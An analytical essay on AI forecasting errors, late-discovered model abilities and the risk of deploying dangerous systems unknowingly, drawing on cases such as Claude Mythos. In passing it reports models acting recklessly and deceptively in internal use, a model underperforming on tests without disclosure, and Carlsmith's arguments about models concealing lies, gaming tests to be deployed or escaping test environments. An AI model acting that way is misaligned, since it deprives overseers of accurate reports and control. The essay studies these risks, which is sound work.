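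Specialised systems have done well on narrower tasks. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the mammograms first. Screening found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. This is strong evidence that AI improves screening, but it doesn't show that AI alone would beat a radiologist. Most such systems look for a single condition in one type of image, so covering a radiologist's normal day's work would take dozens of them.

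Hinton therefore overestimated capability in his five-year prediction. His ten-year version was close on accuracy but too early for AI reading scans unsupervised. In 2023 he said AI would take another 10 to 15 years to match radiologists. If AI passes them in 2027, his original five-year date will have been six years too early and his revised one at least six years too late.

### Revenue grew faster than the optimists expected

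Sales are some evidence of how useful customers find AI. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. (Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12.) The respondents were unusually bullish about AI, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated figure explains nearly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold in a year.

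These forecasters overestimated at least one social effect. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Most of the 2026 forecasts also look too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion between them by the end of the year, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of the year may have been too high.

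Growth has since become less certain. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A widely reported figure of $70 billion in September counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

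The accounting method affects the total but probably doesn't reverse the result. OpenAI's $50 billion and Anthropic's September figure add up to $115 billion. If the stricter method reduced Anthropic's figure by the same proportion as OpenAI's, Anthropic's would be about $46 billion and the total $96 billion, still above what the superforecasters predicted. Ajeya Cotra, who had greatly underestimated revenue in 2025, predicted $110 billion for the three laboratories at the end of 2026, which now looks about right.

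Revenue is only indirect evidence of capability. It can rise because a company finds new customers for the same model, or stall because a competitor offers a better one. OpenAI's revenue plateau therefore does not show that its models have stopped improving, and the growth of 2025 did not prove that they had become several times more capable.

### More code, but not as much more software

Studies of programmers show how much of an increase in activity reaches the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, did double per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. That is good evidence that the extra code was not simply broken. But developers told to double their output can split their work into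 smaller pull requests, and code that is never reversed may still not be useful.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Such a gap can appear even when AI is excellent at coding. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a 180% increase. If nothing else speeds up, the rate of releases is multiplied by

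1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. The calculation is only an illustration, because the 180% is the top of the measured range.

METR's trial of experienced developers measured the time to finish a task, which is a step before release. Neither that trial nor the count of releases measures capability alone. Some of the delay comes from meetings and approvals, and some from work that AI still does poorly, as Hong's tests at Epoch AI showed. If AI can't decide which product is worth building, the missing releases are partly a capability problem.

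### Impressive quickly, useful slowly

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who think AI will soon match humans at most work, but become more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who think this will take longer. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports Patel, though revenue may be a counterexample.

Whether revenue refutes the remark depends on what "useful" means. If it means that customers find AI worth paying for, Patel was wrong about 2025, because usefulness in that sense grew faster than even bullish forecasters expected. If it means that AI replaces workers or transforms the economy, revenue doesn't refute him. A combined $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, so it could double several times without visibly affecting growth. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large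 effects on GDP or employment by now.

Patel's remark therefore accurately describes the economy as a whole and jobs that AI would have to do from start to finish. It is wrong about coding assistants and other products that help a person do part of a job. People bought these tools in large numbers even though the tools could not work alone.

### Which of the sceptics' examples survive

Separating capability from adoption removes some of the sceptics' best-known examples, but most of them remain.

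| Prediction | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines will do any human work within 20 years | Capability |
| Car companies, 2012–2019: driverless cars by 2017–2021 | Capability, since the cars were not safe enough without a driver |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years | Capability |
| Hinton, 2016: people should stop training radiologists | Employment |
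| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any person around the end of 2025 | Capability |
| OpenAI, 2025: agents will do everyday paperwork and bookings | Mostly capability, since the agents often failed |
| Amodei, 2025: AI will write 90% of code within six months | Mostly use |

Five of the seven missed forecasts were about capability, so enthusiasts can't explain away their record by saying that the technology was ready and the public was slow to adopt it. However, a list of famous failures can't be used to estimate how often predictions fail.

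The same rule excludes some upward surprises, such as the 2025 revenue figures and the number of people who tried ChatGPT in its first week. The mathematics results still count, because an AI system that solves an open problem has shown the ability whether or not anyone buys the system.

### Why slow adoption is little protection

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument that misuse is manageable on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on practical obstacles such as the materials, equipment and experience that a biological attack requires. They do not rely on slow adoption, and they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour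 market but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Many people can have access to a dangerous ability even when average use is low. If a chatbot has 500 million users and only 1% use its most capable model, that is 5 million people. Someone looking for help with an attack also has more reason than most to find the strongest model and learn to use it well.

A laboratory has even less delay because its staff can put a new model to work on the company's own code and computers as soon as training ends, before any customer has seen it. If the model has a dangerous ability that nobody knows about, slow adoption elsewhere does not protect the laboratory.

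Slow adoption limits the harm from faulty systems because fewer organisations rely on them. Fewer patients would have been at risk from Epic's sepsis tool if fewer hospitals had installed it. But slow adoption can increase the harm from attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. These organisations may take years to adopt AI tools for finding and fixing their own weaknesses, while an attacker can start using the same tools on the day they come out.

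## How often developers learned of an ability only after building or releasing it

Most of the surprises discussed so far were errors in forecasts of systems that did not exist yet. Unknowing deployment requires a narrower kind of surprise, in which a finished model has an ability that its developer has not found. The timing of the discovery matters because a developer that finds the ability in testing can still change its plans, but by the time users report it, the model has already been released.

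### Abilities that better methods brought out

A language model accepts almost any text as input, so nobody can test everything it might do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* argues that a model's creators may be unaware of most of its abilities even after training, because an ability can stay hidden until someone supplies the right input. For example, the makers of the video game *AI Dungeon* adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that the right inputs would get the game to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them GPT-3's full range of abilities.

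Tests on smaller models are a poor substitute for testing the finished one. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the version with 13 billion parameters and 80% for the full model, which has 175 billion. This jump is a surprise about what training produces, but it isn't an ability found late, because anyone who tests the full model on addition will notice it at once.

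Step-by-step prompting is a better example of a late discovery. In 2022, two years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, researchers published the finding that large models answer many questions much better when asked to reason in steps. The technique worked on existing models, and anyone who could prompt one could use it.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such techniques are worth. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the technique:

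compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

On many benchmarks, matching the improvement from step-by-step prompting would have taken more than nine times as much training compute. The prompting required no further training, though the longer answers cost about ten times as much to produce. For most of the techniques reviewed, matching the improvement would have taken more than five times the training compute, and for some, more than twenty times. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the full GPT-3 on several benchmarks with about a twentieth of the training compute.

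These gains can be converted into time. Effective computing power has grown about 10.7-fold a year, according to the figures that corrected Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. At that rate, a ninefold gain is worth

ln 9 / ln 10.7 = 0.93 years

A developer who tested a model without step-by-step prompting would therefore have underestimated its abilities on those benchmarks by about 11 months of progress. This figure is rough because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and could often calculate only a minimum. They also warn that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks.

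Some of the techniques add a new ability instead of revealing an existing one. The largest gains in mathematics, more than 2,000-fold on two benchmarks, came from further training on carefully cleaned scientific text combined with a vote among many answers. Minerva, which used this method, exceeded the predictions of Jacob Steinhardt's forecasters in 2022. The further training used about 10% as much computing power as the original training, so Minerva had learned something new. But the distinction matters little to a developer deciding whether to release a model's files, because outsiders can do the extra training.

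Developers keep finding such gains in their own models. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the team behind OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average score from 35 to 48 between two versions without changing most of the original training.

Anthropic found a large gain from changing the software around a model. One of its tests measures how much faster a model can make a piece of code run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with about 8 hours of skilled work and a 300-fold speedup with about 40, so the model was just short of the 8-hour mark with the standard software and well past the 40-hour mark with the experimental version.

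METR (2024) and Davidson and colleagues both recommend a safety margin for gains that someone may find later. If T is the score at which a model becomes dangerous and later techniques might multiply its score by g, the developer should act when the measured score reaches

T / g

If 300 had been a danger level in Anthropic's test, a gain (g) of 427/190, or about 2.25, would have meant acting at about 133. Choosing g is hard because a developer can't know how much a technique that nobody has invented will add.

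### What experts expected in biology

Some specialists expected to wait years for an ability that AI already had or was about to reach. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most participants expected it would take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

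The experts' forecast was off by more than five years, and by their own estimates the error mattered. Their median estimate for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. They also thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. In a related scenario, protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%.

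Other models on the market had been approaching this level for some time. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts who took the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% and o1 89%. Their developers had released all three before the test was published, GPT-4o almost a year before. The public was therefore using a model that could outscore a typical specialist on these questions before most people could have known it.

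It is harder to tell whether the developers were equally surprised. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, mentions an earlier version of the same virology test among the company's standard checks. OpenAI may therefore have known before outsiders did, but this doesn't show what its staff had expected.

A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found an error in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Half of the novices could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

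| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five novices succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. It is still good evidence against the large benefit that most forecasters expected, and the forecasts from virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate.

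The two studies are compatible because the written test measured what models know, where the surprise was upward, and the trial measured how much they help novices, where it was downward. A model can answer questions about an experiment better than a specialist and still not give a beginner the practical skill to carry it out. Similarly, the chatbots in the Oxford trial could identify the right diagnosis but did not help patients find it. After learning the result of the novice trial, forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if it were repeated in 2026.

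OpenAI's risk ratings fall between the two. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its biological and related risk rating to "high" in 2025, which it did. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* defines a "high" model in biology and chemistry as one that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that many forecasters doubted, apparently correctly, that models could devise truly new threats, but that a model could also reach "high" by helping people with basic training.

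GPT-5.2 came out months after the models in the laboratory trial, so the trial doesn't contradict Epoch AI's view that GPT-5.2 met this standard. But the rating may partly reflect caution, so it is stronger evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously than that the ability existed.

### Claude Mythos

The best-documented case of a developer surprised by its finished model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic says signs during training suggested the model would be very strong overall. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour internal review to check that a model would not damage its own systems before giving staff wide access. An early version passed, and staff began using it on February 24.

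Tests then revealed what Anthropic calls a "striking leap" in the model's computer security skills. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Within six weeks of staff gaining access, Anthropic decided to give the model only to selected organisations that would use it for defence.

Anthropic has not published any forecast of Mythos's security skills, so the evidence that these skills surprised its staff comes from interviews. In *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic's New Hacker AI*, Tangermann quotes the head of the company's red team, which attacks its models to find dangers, as saying that "within hours" they knew the model was different. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who tests Anthropic's models for such skills, was "staggered" when he tried it in February, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in OODA Loop's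 *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*.

Both accounts came out after the announcement, when stories of alarmed experts were also good publicity. They are more believable because Anthropic gave up revenue by not putting its best model on general sale, and because *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company had not trained the model on security tasks. The skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, so staff had less reason to expect them than if security had been a training goal.

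The jump was also too large for the usual tests to measure. On Cybench, the hacking benchmark that forecasters had underestimated most in 2025, Mythos solved all 35 tasks Anthropic ran, every time it tried, so the score could not show how much more the model could do. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that no public test of this kind was hard enough when Anthropic announced the model. Harder ones appeared within weeks. On one, which used 898 flaws that software makers had already fixed, Mythos turned 157 into working attacks within the two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

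People who had followed the trend were probably less surprised. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, called Mythos a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, and said that two years earlier the best models could barely do beginner-level security tasks.

Critics doubted Anthropic's evidence. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that similar models also report plausible-sounding flaws in code that has none. Without the rate of false alarms, readers could not tell whether Anthropic's published successes were typical. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, said a growing number of people wondered whether Anthropic was crying wolf.

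The tests in May partly address this objection, because a model scored only if its attack worked. But they gave the model a known flaw to exploit, so they didn't measure how many false alarms it raises when it searches for new flaws. There is therefore strong evidence that Mythos was far better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but weaker evidence about how efficiently it finds them.

Internal use produced further surprises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour, including reckless and deceptive actions, appeared only after the 24-hour review, while staff were using early versions under monitoring. These surprises concerned the model's tendencies more than its abilities, but they still show that the review missed problems that emerged over weeks of ordinary work.

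Some Anthropic staff also overestimated Mythos's research ability, claiming in the first weeks that it had made major contributions on its own. When the company checked, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a person's idea. Anthropic was thus surprised upward by the model's hacking and downward by its research, as one would expect if AI abilities are uneven.

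### Who was surprised, and when

| Case | Who was surprised | When | Precautions already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting, 2022 | Developers and outsiders | About two years after GPT-3 came out | None aimed at such a gain |
| Specialist answers in virology, 2024–2025 | Outside experts; no record for developers | After the release of several capable models | Fewer than OpenAI later required for a "high" rating |
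| OpenAI's "high" biological rating, 2025 | Outside forecasters | When OpenAI raised the rating | Yes, extra safeguards accompanied the rating |
| Mythos's hacking skills, 2026 | Anthropic's own testers | After training, before release | A 24-hour review, aimed at a different danger |
| Mythos's reckless behaviour, 2026 | Anthropic's staff | During internal use | Monitoring of internal use |

Developers were clearly surprised in three of the five cases, but step-by-step prompting was the only ability they learned of after a public release. It was also the least dangerous of the five when researchers found it. No developer in these cases released a model to the public and then learned that it had a seriously dangerous ability. This is the sceptics' strongest point, since testing worked in the case where it mattered most.

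Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos after its discovery. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for its most dangerous abilities, and that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies. Anthropic (2026) has since offered security teams three levels of access, which include newer Mythos models.

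Developers have also taken precautions against dangers they could not confirm. Anthropic applied strong filters even though it found it hard to tell whether Mythos could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's researchers trained an open model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve after release. On most of the tests they reported, the model performed about as well as other companies' open models already did. They had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison understates how dangerous the others could become.

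Such caution sometimes turns out to be unnecessary. OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it did not know what effects the model might have. A commentary on Anthropic's report, *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but the concern reasonable at the time. A developer that acts before it has proof will sometimes overestimate the danger.

These precautions, however, cover only dangers that somebody had already named, such as weapons and hacking. Nobody would have had a reason to write a filter or a test for an ability that had not occurred to anyone.

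Flaws in tests for known dangers can also make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic reports finding oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos that could have led it to underestimate models. One bug limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. Another error marked correct Cybench answers as wrong. Anthropic reran the Opus 4.6 tests affected by the first bug, and its earlier conclusions did not change. Outside testers had less time than the tasks needed, and Mythos was still improving on security tasks when it reached their output limit, so their results are minimum estimates.

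A model's own behaviour can also lower its score. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had underperformed on some tasks without disclosing it, and Anthropic checked Mythos for similar behaviour on tests of dangerous abilities.

### The missing record

No laboratory publishes a full log of abilities it discovered late. The known cases come from voluntary reports, interviews and outside tests, so they can't show how often such discoveries happen. Companies have much more reason to report a danger they caught in time than one a customer found first. The record also omits abilities that nobody has found yet.

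A useful log would record when a model finished training, when staff and customers first got access, and when someone first observed each important ability. It would also record who found the ability, how they found it, and whether earlier versions of the model had it. A laboratory could get much of this information by retesting old models whenever a better prompt or tool appeared. It could publish the dates and still keep hazardous details confidential.

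Laboratories could even estimate how much they are missing, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams would search the same model separately. If one finds n₁ abilities, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one team found 20 abilities and another found 15, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total would be 25. Together the teams would have found 23, leaving about two undiscovered. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every ability is equally easy to find. In practice both teams would probably think of the same dangers first, so the number left undiscovered would tend to be higher than estimated.

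## What the balance of surprises implies for dangerous systems deployed unknowingly

There is no full record of abilities that developers found late, so sceptics have to argue from the general record of capability surprises. They argue that if people mostly expect too much of AI, a developer should rarely mistake a dangerous system for a safe one. A simple model shows when this inference works.

### When overestimation protects

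Suppose a developer's estimate of a model's ability equals the true ability plus a bias b and a random error with a spread of s. The model is dangerous if its ability is above a certain line, and its true ability is one unit above that line. The developer wrongly judges the model safe if the estimate falls below the line. The chance of this is

Φ(−(1 + b)/s)

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve, centred on 0 with a spread of 1, that lies below x.

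| Bias (b) | Spread (s) | Chance of judging the dangerous model safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 16% |
| −1 | 1 | 50% |

The sceptics have a valid point. A developer that overestimates capabilities by one unit on average unknowingly deploys a dangerous system about a seventh as often as an unbiased developer, because only a much larger random error would push its estimate below the danger threshold.

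But greater uncertainty cancels the protection. If the spread doubles, the chance goes back up to 16%, so a developer that expects too much but is very unsure is no safer than an unbiased developer with better information. To rely on the sceptics' argument, we would need to know the spread of developers' errors as well as their direction.

Expert assessments of a model's dangerous abilities can vary widely. In September 2026, Anthropic published experts' ratings of how much its Claude Mythos 5.1 model would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning they thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it a 0. They may have explored different scenarios, but if a developer had consulted only one of them, its conclusion could have depended heavily on which one it chose.

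If developers make 30 independent judgements of this kind, each with a 2.3% chance of clearing a dangerous model, the chance of clearing at least one is about 50%.

### Average error and error near a danger line

The record of surprises averages over many abilities, but a release decision can depend on just one. If a developer overestimates nine of a model's abilities by one unit each and underestimates its hacking ability by one unit, the average bias is +0.8. With that average and a spread of 1, the formula gives a 3.6% chance of missing the danger. But the bias for hacking is −1, so the real chance is 50%.

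Real errors vary in this way even within one subject. Experts underestimated AI on the written virology test, but in the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), AI helped novices far less than forecasters had expected. A developer who averaged the two errors would learn little about either danger.

Tests for dangerous abilities may also have a bias of their own. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model an evaluation as a search for the most dangerous thing a system can do. The result is a lower bound, because the search can miss something. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of missing a system that is d units above the line is

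e^(−kd)

where k is the sensitivity. For a system one unit above the line, this is 37% when k is 1 and 5% when k is 3. In this model, tests never overestimate the danger, however much the public overestimates AI.

Real tests can err in both directions. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' safety checks, partly because the automatic scoring can pass designs that would not produce a working virus. The scoring can also reject approaches that might work. Developers can add a safety margin to a low result, but we can't assume that the final judgement leans towards overestimation just because most commentary does.

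It has become harder to judge whether models near a dangerous-capability threshold have crossed it. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty".

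The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to it and to the threshold for automated AI research. Its section on the risk from misaligned models lists ways the assessment could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Each of these would make a model look safer than it is.

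### The argument from unequal costs

Even if dangerous underestimates are rare, they could matter more than all the overestimates together. Suppose that out of 100 judgements about new models, 80 are overestimates that cost 1 each in delay and unnecessary safeguards. One is a dangerous underestimate that costs 1,000, and the other 19 cost nothing. The totals are

overestimates: 80 × 1 = 80

underestimates: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

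The overestimates outnumber the underestimate 80 to 1, but the underestimate accounts for 93% of the total cost. The two costs would be equal if dangerous underestimates occurred at a rate of

0.80 × 1 / 1,000 = 0.08%

or once in 1,250 judgements.

These numbers are made up, including the assumptions that one judgement in 100 is a dangerous underestimate and that such a mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. Counting surprises isn't enough to tell which kind matters more, because the answer also depends on how much harm each kind does. If a dangerous underestimate did only 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the overestimates would be the larger problem.

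### Objections to the cost argument

Critics can reply that a large enough assumed cost would justify anything. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, and let C be the cost of releasing a dangerous model, where holding back a harmless one costs 1. Holding the model back is cheaper on average when

p > 1 / (1 + C)

With C at 1,000, a developer should hold back any model with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. With C at a million, the limit falls to about one in a million. No test could show that a model is that safe, so the developer would never release anything.

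The objection is right about costs that people choose freely. The remedy is to use estimates that evidence can change, and to count the benefits of release too. For example, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI with top virologists' skills would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 1.2 percentage points. That is at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year before any safeguards, which a government could compare with the lives the same models might save through medical research.

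Such estimates are still very uncertain. When Parry and colleagues asked about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Forecasters did revise their estimates in response to evidence, though not by much. After they learned how little AI had helped the novices in the laboratory, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The potential harm is a good reason to take rare underestimates seriously, but a developer can't use it to determine exactly how cautious to be.

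False alarms also waste money and reduce trust. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked many harmless biology questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August, though it still barred work that could be used for harm, such as virology and toxicology. Researchers who are often blocked may switch to a less careful company's model, and people who have heard many false warnings may ignore a real one.

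False alarms have real drawbacks, but these are often temporary because a company can loosen a safeguard within weeks, as Anthropic did, whereas it may be unable to undo a dangerous release. Acting early can also be useful practice. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons-related misuse before it knew whether the model needed them. This gave the company time to test and improve the protections, and it now applies similar ones to newer models as a precaution.

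Another objection is that overestimates can be dangerous too, because people may trust a weak system with serious work. Suppose a system is one unit *below* the ability its job requires. The chance that its developer wrongly judges it good enough is

Φ((b − 1)/s)

With a spread of 1, this is 16% for an unbiased developer and 50% for one that overestimates by one unit. The same bias that cuts the chance of missing a dangerous ability from 16% to 2.3% triples the chance of trusting a system that isn't up to the job. Hospitals that relied on Epic's sepsis tool and the pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi suffered from this kind of error. This objection changes the totals, since some of the 80 overestimates should be weighted far above 1, but it doesn't support the sceptics.

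Sceptics can also point out that developers have released many powerful models without a catastrophe, which is evidence that dangerous underestimates are rare. If every release carries the same risk, then after n releases without a catastrophe we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. Ruling out the break-even rate of 0.08% would therefore take about 3,750 releases without a catastrophe.

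The models in those releases would also have to be capable of causing the catastrophe. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's earlier releases therefore provide little evidence about the risk from models at that level.

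Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives another reason not to infer safety from a lack of past incidents. Carlsmith expects weak systems with bad aims to misbehave in ways that people notice, providing "warning shots". More capable systems would be better at predicting what people will catch, so incidents could become rarer even if the problem remained. Developers might also correct only the behaviour they see. For example, if they penalise a model for lies they detect, it may learn to tell only lies they can't detect. Nobody knows how common this will be, but a fall in incidents could reflect better concealment rather than safer systems.

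### Whose bias matters

The bias in the formula is that of the people who decide whether to release the model. Suppose the public overestimates a model by one unit, while the release team underestimates it by half a unit. With a spread of 1, a member of the public would have a 2.3% chance of judging the model safe, and the team would have a 31% chance. Only the team can release the model, so the public's overestimate does not reduce the risk of a mistaken release.

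The release team also has an incentive to conclude that a model falls below a danger threshold, because crossing it would mean delay or costly safeguards. A company can therefore underestimate a model's dangers while exaggerating its coding ability.

A company's judgement that a model is below a threshold can be close and draw criticism, as Anthropic's did for automated AI research. In September 2026 the company concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold, partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. The factor of 1.7 that forecasters derived from METR's assessment that autumn is less than a doubling, but METR's range was wide enough that the true figure could be above it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on the next version, wrote that readers were "being gaslit" about this threat. Anthropic's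 conclusion depended on its own judgement of an uncertain quantity, though the dispute doesn't prove that the conclusion was wrong.

The number of developers also matters. If five build similar dangerous models and their errors are independent, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release. With a spread of 1, the chance that at least one judges its model safe is 58% if they are unbiased and 11% if each overestimates by one unit. Carlsmith makes the same point without numbers and compares it to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overvalues an item wins the auction. Developers that use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one errs but raises the chance that they all do.

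Grey and Segerie argue that organisations base deployment decisions on forecasts that keep underestimating near-term progress. This probably overstates the role of forecasts in the release decision itself, because by then the developer has a finished model to test. Forecasts matter more for preparation, since safeguards take time to build. Anthropic had protections ready for Opus 4 because, when it released an earlier model, it expected that the next ones might need them. A developer that expected slower progress would have been less prepared, even if its tests had then found the danger.

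### Releasing a system known to be dangerous

Developers' ignorance is only one part of the wider case for catastrophic risk. Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy an AI system that can plan, understands its situation and would, in some circumstances, seek power in ways nobody intended. He starts with the sceptic's view that people don't usually use technology they know to be unsafe. If engineers couldn't build reliable aircraft, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to keep dying in crashes. Failures are also expensive, and the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly.

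In his reply, Carlsmith separates what decision-makers believe about a system from what they stand to gain or lose. Wrong beliefs lead people to deploy dangerous systems unknowingly, and he thinks a system trying to get deployed might encourage those beliefs by behaving well during tests. But developers with accurate beliefs might still deploy a dangerous system for profit, power or prestige, or to stop a competitor from deploying one first. A system could also break out of a test environment without anyone deciding to deploy it.

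One reason for a well-informed developer to go ahead is that other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a release that has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 worth of harm, of which the developer itself would suffer 500. Its expected loss is

0.01 × 500 = 5

so the release pays. The expected loss to everyone is 100, ten times what the developer gains. Better tests would not change this decision, because the developer already knows the odds.

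Competition makes restraint harder because rivals can catch up while a developer works on safety. A system's usefulness adds to the pressure to deploy it. Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and can design vaccines, win elections or make a billion dollars for whoever uses them. He expects some people would use them despite knowing the risk, especially during a pandemic, and that those who refused would fall behind.

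Other industries offer evidence for both sides. Grey and Segerie point to Ford, which kept producing the Pinto after finding that its fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision, because it calculated that lawsuits would cost less than recalls. They also note that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely by cutting safety, since regulators can refuse approval and patients can sue. Carlsmith also mentions drugs, and accepts that the strength of such pressures in AI is an empirical question. Laws and liability can therefore reduce the risk that companies knowingly deploy dangerous systems, but preventing them from doing so unknowingly requires better tests.

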